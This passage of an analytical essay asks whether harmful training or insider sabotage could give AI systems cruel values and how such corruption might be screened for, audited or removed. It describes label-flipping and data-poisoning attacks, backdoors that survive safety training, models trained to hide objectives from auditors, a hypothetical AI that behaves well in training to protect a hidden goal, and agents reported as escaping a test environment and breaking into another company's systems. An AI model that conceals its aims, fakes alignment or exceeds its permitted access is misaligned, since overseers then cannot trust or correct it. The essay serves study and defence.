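The models in the last three rows behaved badly but always described themselves as aligned. They also disowned harmful answers they had written. When the code-trained model was shown its own answer next to an invented alternative, it picked its own 97 per cent of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time if it was very harmful. The model trained on financial advice, however, claimed 99 per cent of its very harmful answers.

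This doesn't settle what goals any of the models has. A cruel agent could lie about itself, and a model playing a villain would call itself a villain because the part requires it. Still, the mismatch is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful training installs one self-consistent evil character. Training on insecure code doesn't always lead to the same self-description either, since Betley and colleagues' version of GPT-4o rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100. Weckauff and colleagues worked mostly with one model, although early tests on a Llama model showed a similar split.

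Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play any character consistently. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models from four families to play 100 different people and, as each person, answer 30 moral questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 19 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were a 0 or a 5. This rose to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code.

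Answers also became less repeatable. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the highest and lowest answers to the same question by the same character differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. The models showed no clear loss on a general knowledge test. Ordinary training accounts for some of the instability, since a measure of repeatability fell by an average of 60 per cent with secure code and 75 per cent with insecure code. Costa and Vicente also tested assigned characters, so their results bear only indirectly on the model's own character.

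Training a model directly for a dark personality doesn't produce exactly the intended one either. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to be Machiavellian (scheming and manipulative), narcissistic or psychopathic. On a standard questionnaire, all of them scored highest for Machiavellianism, including those trained to be psychopathic. The models already leaned that way before fine-tuning, which may explain part of the result. None of these traits is the same as wanting others to suffer. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) notes that people with these traits understand others' emotions without sharing them.

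### What a cruel system would pay

A good test for cruelty is whether a model chooses to cause suffering when it gains nothing else by doing so. Suppose a robot can clean a patient's wound in two equally effective ways, and nobody has told it which to use. The painless way earns 10 points towards the robot's other goals, and the painful way earns 10 − c. A model that is indifferent to pain has no reason to prefer the painful way when c is 0, and has a reason to avoid it when c is 1. If a model keeps choosing the painful way until c reaches 4, it values the patient's pain at about 4 points.

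Animal researchers measure how strongly an animal values something by offering it a series of choices in which it must sacrifice more each time to get that thing. They call the result a demand curve. The method can work on language models. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers gave three Qwen models a button that ended a pain-like state inside the model, and made the alternatives to pressing it more and more valuable. Models also have preferences stable enough to measure. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), they have strong and consistent preferences about how to spend their time, many of which their developers don't seem to have chosen.

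Even if the technician's robot gives up a lot to use the painful method, that alone wouldn't prove it is cruel. If it is cruel, it should still choose that method when the request is worded differently or ends with a few random words, and when the patient and task are quite unlike anything in its training, where Li and colleagues would expect little harm. It should no longer prefer the method if the patient is under anaesthetic, because a robot that still does may be spiteful or destructive without caring about pain. The test also shouldn't read like a scene from a thriller, because a model that is only playing a villain may make the same sacrifice to stay in character.

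None of the experiments on emergent misalignment described here included such a test. In most, researchers asked a model questions and had another model grade its answers. The reward-model study measured a preference that the model could express without giving anything up.

The closest tests of cruelty come from economic games. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human participants could spend their own tokens to destroy another person's bonus, at a rate of one to five, with nothing to gain. The game was designed to measure resentment of people who had used AI to do the work, which is different from a wish to see them suffer. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports a game in which a Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent had made an aggressive move. This meets the requirement that the model give something up, but the model may have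 been trying to win, and lowering a game score doesn't make anyone suffer.

A model's behaviour in a single round of a game can also look malicious when nothing like a grudge is involved. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes models that paid to punish other players. Some punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before being punished themselves. Being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing others in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12. The paper calls this behaviour reflexive.

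Deliberate training has produced a great deal of cruel text and, in reward models, a strong preference for harmful answers. None of these results shows a model that would give something up to make a person suffer. The training may not instil cruelty, or nobody may have tested for it in the right way.

### How spite could take hold

In all these experiments, models learn harmful behaviour from examples of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's four routes to spite, described in the first section, include some that require no cruel training data, such as contests that only the top scorer survives. An attacker who controlled the training environment could set up such contests.

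Learning to punish could also make agents cruel. Agents might learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish forever anyone who cheats even once. If the threat works, no agent ever carries it out. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that training then never penalises the punishment for being far too harsh. The agents might also come to like punishing cheats for its own sake, if that is simpler to learn than working out when punishment is useful. Something similar may have happened in people. The center cites a review which suggests that people taking revenge don't consciously calculate whether it will deter anyone, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

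Whether an early push of this kind would last is a separate matter. The center considers a world in which an AI's final goal depends heavily on the order in which it learns things, which it calls high path dependence:

1. Early in training, the system picks up rough motives that help it score well, such as "harm players who take my share".
2. At some point, these motives settle into a fairly coherent goal.
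3. The system understands by then that it is in training. It behaves well in order to get a high score and protect the goal until it is free to pursue it.

In that world, an early push affects the final goal only if whoever gives it can reliably influence which motives form early on, and those motives reliably influence the final goal. The center was thinking of developers who want to prevent spite in an AI that turns out misaligned in other ways. The same conditions apply to a saboteur who wants to cause spite while his colleagues carry out the rest of the training.

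If training has low path dependence, the order in which a system learns things doesn't matter, and its final goal depends on what scores best in training and what kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. Later training would erase the effect of early sabotage, so the saboteur would have to change what training rewards. Even that would work only if training doesn't favour systems that hide their real aims and the learned goal carries over to new situations as he intended.

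Emergent misalignment provides mixed evidence on the first condition. Nobody expected training on insecure code to make a chatbot express admiration for Nazis, which suggests that people are bad at predicting what a model will learn from its training. But Li and colleagues could predict a good deal about where the harm would appear from measurements taken before training. There is no comparable evidence on the second condition, since none of these models appears to have a settled goal that it protects. If anything, a few thousand examples at the end of training were enough to disturb a character that the developer had spent far more effort on. Spite taught early in training might be just as fragile, and later retraining might remove it.

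The technician with his own copy of the model can avoid part of this problem, because nobody will train it after him and weaken what he taught it. He still has to turn harmful behaviour into a lasting goal, and he can't look inside the model to check whether he has.

### A written goal and a trained one

Writing the goal by hand removes that doubt. The formula for the toy care robot from the first section treats a minute of pain as equal in badness to five missed meals. If the technician changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus, the robot will give up as many as five meals for one more minute of pain. Anyone who can read the file can see this trade-off without plotting a demand curve or running any other experiment. The robot doesn't slip in and out of character, and adding a few random words to a request doesn't make it kind. By the definition used here, it is more clearly cruel than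 any of the fine-tuned chatbots, at least if "minutes of pain" really measures pain.

That condition is hard to meet, because a pain monitor's readings can rise when nobody is suffering. By contrast, a language model can infer from its training text that a proud man may mind being fed by a machine more than being burned, but no experiment so far has shown that training can make it care about hurting him.

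## Whether corrupted values can be found and removed

If the technician changes a sign in the care robot's formula, a colleague who opens the file can undo the change by typing one character. A trained network's values aren't written in a formula that someone can read. Its owners can check the data before training, question the finished model or examine its internal activity, and retrain it if they find something wrong, though each of these methods works only some of the time.

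### Checking rules before they take effect

Many software companies require code review for changes to important systems. A colleague compares the old lines with the new ones and has to approve the change before it goes live. Programmers can also sign their changes with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm who signed a change and that nobody has altered it since.

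A reviewer can still miss something, so formal verification is stricter. Someone states a property that the rules must always have, and a program checks whether it holds in every possible case. For example, take a simplified version of De Sanctis and colleagues' rule about food between meals, with an added clause that the robot serves the meal if the patient asks at a mealtime. The property to check is that whenever she asks for food while her glucose is low, she gets food and the nurse is informed. Suppose the technician deletes the clause about low glucose.

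| Mealtime? | Low glucose? | Original rule | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Explains | Explains |
| No | Yes | Gives snack, informs nurse | Explains (property fails) |
| Yes | No | Serves meal | Serves meal |
| Yes | Yes | Serves meal, doesn't inform nurse (property fails) | Serves meal, doesn't inform nurse (property fails) |

The check finds the sabotage and the exact circumstances in which it matters. It also finds an honest mistake in the last row, which the programmer can fix by having the robot report low glucose at any hour. A rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million cases, and a computer can go through them in seconds.

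But a proof covers only the property someone thought to specify. A patient who has fainted from low glucose doesn't ask for food, so the corrected rule would pass the check and still not help her. The technician could also weaken the property when he weakens the rule, which is a good reason to put different people in charge of the two files.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024, a trusted insider put a backdoor into xz Utils, a free set of file-compression tools whose code anyone could read. Most versions of Linux, the operating system on most internet servers, include xz Utils. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, unpaid and largely alone. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer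 and, in February and March 2024, released two versions containing the backdoor. It would have let whoever held a certain key run commands on many Linux machines through their remote login service.

Jia Tan had signed the releases, but his valid signatures proved only that the releases came from him. The code was open, but that didn't help much either, because a crucial piece was in the released packages and not in the public history of changes, where reviewers usually look.

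Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while testing something else. He noticed logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the bad versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

So readable code is a protection only if somebody independent reads the version that people actually run. But once Freund had pointed to the right place, other specialists could work out what the program did. The right place is much harder to find in a trained network, and nobody can yet determine the network's goals even after finding it.

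### Screening what a model learns from

The nearest equivalent of a code review for a learned system is reading its training data. At one preference pair a minute, 102,000 pairs would take one person 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Developers therefore need a way to choose which pairs to examine closely.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, ranked about that many pairs from two public datasets on safety. They trained small reward models on the pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona, to split each reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features. They looked for features whose activity differed most between the preferred and the rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o judged highly relevant to safety. Leaving out an adjustment for length, each pair's score is

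(safe − unsafe activity in the preferred answer) − (safe − unsafe activity in the rejected answer).

Suppose the careful tea handover scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the careless one 1 − 3 = −2. If a rater prefers the careful one, the pair scores 6. If the technician swaps the label, the score becomes −6, and the pair should fall towards the bottom of the ranking.

When Shi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 4 per cent of pairs and trained again, the smaller reward model's score on a standard safety test rose from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Discarding 4 per cent at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10 per cent worked slightly less well than discarding 4 per cent, probably because it also removed rare borderline cases that the model needed. These gains came from cleaning ordinary, messy data, so we can't infer from them what share of planted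 labels the method would catch.

The ranking is also useful to an insider, because it shows which labels matter most. Flipping the top-ranked 5 per cent cut the smaller model's safety score to 71.8 without hurting its score on ordinary conversation, while flipping 5 per cent at random did almost nothing. The method also relies on an honest majority, because it counts a feature as safe if that feature is more active in the answers that raters preferred. If the head of the company hired raters who mostly preferred cruelty, the honest labels would rank at the bottom.

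In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed another screen that uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity associated with character traits such as malice. Lambert notes that a program can find a persona vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. The program has the model produce some answers that show the trait and some that don't, averages the activity for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

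A real model's activity consists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the activity averages (4, 3) for malicious answers and (1, −1) for kind ones, the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. To test a batch of training data, the developer runs it through the model and measures how far the average activity extends in that direction. A batch that averages (2, 5) scores (2 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 5.2, and one that averages (3, 0) scores 1.8, so the first deserves closer inspection.

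Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model's character while it runs. They can add the vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data puts less pressure on the model to develop it.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested such screens on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Before any training, answers that were more wrong scored higher for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. Two ordinary content filters flagged 76 to 99 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. But the filters missed some data that made models misaligned, and persona vectors didn't show how badly a dataset would affect a model. Qureshi reports that Owain Evans doubts whether one of the newer tools for reading a model's activity could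 find a dormant backdoor.

### Auditing a finished model

Even if the data looked fine and the robot is already at work, auditors may still be able to find corrupted values. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even where those reward models were faulty, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights (its internal numbers) and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model messages did not. One failure is thin evidence, but it makes sense that auditors do better when they can search the data that taught a model its objective.

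Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for an AI auditor to investigate. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of steering users into emotional attachment, and trained it not to confess. The auditor, a version of Claude, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

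| What the auditor could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt audits because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false confessions. Tools for looking inside the model raised the success rate on the easiest group of models to audit from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but slightly lowered it on the hardest group. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group and 22 per cent on the hardest.

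One of the 14 behaviours resembles a grudge against a single patient. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor limited to conversation rarely found this behaviour. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model repeatedly wrote as users from Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained less heavily not to disclose it.

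None of the hidden behaviours was cruelty. The auditor was also a fairly small model with a limited budget, so better auditors may succeed more often. But the designs differ most here. The formal check of the food rule covered every case and found every failure, whereas the best of these audits failed about four times in ten even with ten guesses.

### What later training does to bad behaviour

Training a model on good examples may not remove corruption that a developer suspects but can't find. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models, then put the models through the usual safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive training on good examples, RLHF and even training designed to draw out bad behaviour and correct it. In some cases the corrective training taught models to better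 recognise the cues that triggered their backdoors, so they looked safer than they were.

Other backdoors are less persistent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoors it studied. All of them worked almost perfectly at first, but how fast they faded depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in.

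Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more roundabout method. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's cue trains a second backdoor into the model and then trains it out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original ones. Sometimes the old cue survived but triggered the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's. Training out the second backdoor removed almost all the remaining original ones. In one case where the researchers examined the model's internal activity, they still found traces of the old cue, although the model behaved normally.

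This result is more encouraging than the 2024 one but doesn't overturn it. Huang and colleagues used one fairly small model and installed every backdoor by fine-tuning. The defender's cues also came from the same short list of types as the attacker's, such as places and languages. That probably helped, and a real defender wouldn't know which types to try.

Emergent misalignment looked much easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 200 harmless examples, after which it no longer gave misaligned answers on their tests. They also found that activity in the toxic persona feature sometimes rose before those tests detected any misalignment, so developers could use it as an early warning.

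The tests consisted of general questions, however, and these can miss remaining misalignment, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer like a piece of code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common. The rate was still only 0.41 per cent, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

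Mixing good data with bad hid the misalignment and removed much less of it than adding good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In a similar test, which mixed 20 per cent insecure code with ordinary chats, the rate was below 0.4 per cent on general questions and 22.3 per cent when the instructions resembled a coding task.

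If care robots behave the same way, one that had learned cruelty from lessons about hot drinks might pass every general inspection after retraining and still be dangerous when serving hot drinks. At a rate of 0.41 per cent, a robot that serves ten hot drinks a day would misbehave about once every 24 days. An inspector could find this by thoroughly testing how the robot serves hot drinks, but only if somebody had recorded what the bad lessons were about.

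### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring an old copy avoids most of these difficulties, because developers can discard the corruption without understanding it. Just as programmers keep every past version of their code, AI developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the network's numbers at various stages of training. A checkpoint from before the sabotage contains none of it. OpenAI took about a day to replace its flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. If a clean copy exists, a learned system is nearly as easy to repair as a hand-coded one.

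But the owner has to know when the corruption began. Linux distributors quickly replaced the two bad releases of xz, but Jia Tan had been contributing for more than two years, and developers argued about whether to return to a version he had never touched. They could read his other changes one by one and keep the good ones. Nobody can reliably do that with a neural network, because later training adjusts numbers that the bad training also changed. Going back to a checkpoint means losing everything the model has learned since. If the bad material was in the original internet text, as with the 250 poisoned documents, the last clean checkpoint may have had almost no training, and the developer would have to pay for the whole training run again.

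Restoring a clean version also doesn't stop people who have already downloaded a corrupted model or program from running it.

### Defences that would narrow the gap

The most useful addition a developer of learned systems could make is a record of where each piece of training data came from, who labelled it and which versions of the model learned from it. The developer could sign each batch of labels on arrival, as is done with code, so that any later change would be detectable. If the technician came under suspicion, his employer could pull out his labels, pick a checkpoint from before they arrived, and test the robot on the subjects he had rated. An auditor could also use the record to check whether the constitution that a company publishes is the one it used in training. The record wouldn't reveal that a label was malicious, just as Jia Tan's signature didn't reveal a backdoor.

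A limit on each person's influence would make it harder for the technician to corrupt the system's values, even before anyone suspected him. The limit should apply to each subject separately, because 120 labels about hot drinks can reverse a preference even if they are a tiny share of the whole dataset. If nobody may supply more than 5 per cent of the labels on any subject, the technician would need eight accomplices to pass the 44 per cent threshold for reversing a preference that nine in ten honest raters share. Robust rules for combining ratings, such as taking the median, also help.

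Requiring several people to approve a change would protect both designs, and it addresses the weakness in xz most directly, since one person could write, package and sign a release. In the earlier example of 20 developers, the chance that at least one would score very high on the Dark Factor was 46 per cent, but the chance that at least two would is about 12 per cent, and those two would also have to find each other. For a learned system, approval has to cover the data, the raters' instructions and the training settings as well as the code. A second signature adds little protection if the colleague signs out of habit, and the requirement doesn't restrain the head of the company, who can appoint everyone whose approval she needs.

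So far, companies have largely set the terms of outside audits. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier AI didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only narrowly defined events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A company that discovered a sabotaged model before it hurt anyone might not have to report the sabotage either.

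Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested how far other resources can make up for limited access. They varied how much of a model's inner workings an auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large a program it could use to analyse the answers. When estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more questions and more computing power helped more than access did. When detecting lies by large language models, a small amount of access to the inner workings gave most of the benefit.

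Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. In that test, the developer sometimes reported a model's response to one input as its response to another, and the auditor had to tell which responses were genuine. The models were very small, so the result may not hold for chatbots. But a company head who wanted a cruel robot could try the same trick by showing inspectors a kind robot's answers. Auditors who can only send questions and read the answers would have difficulty noticing.
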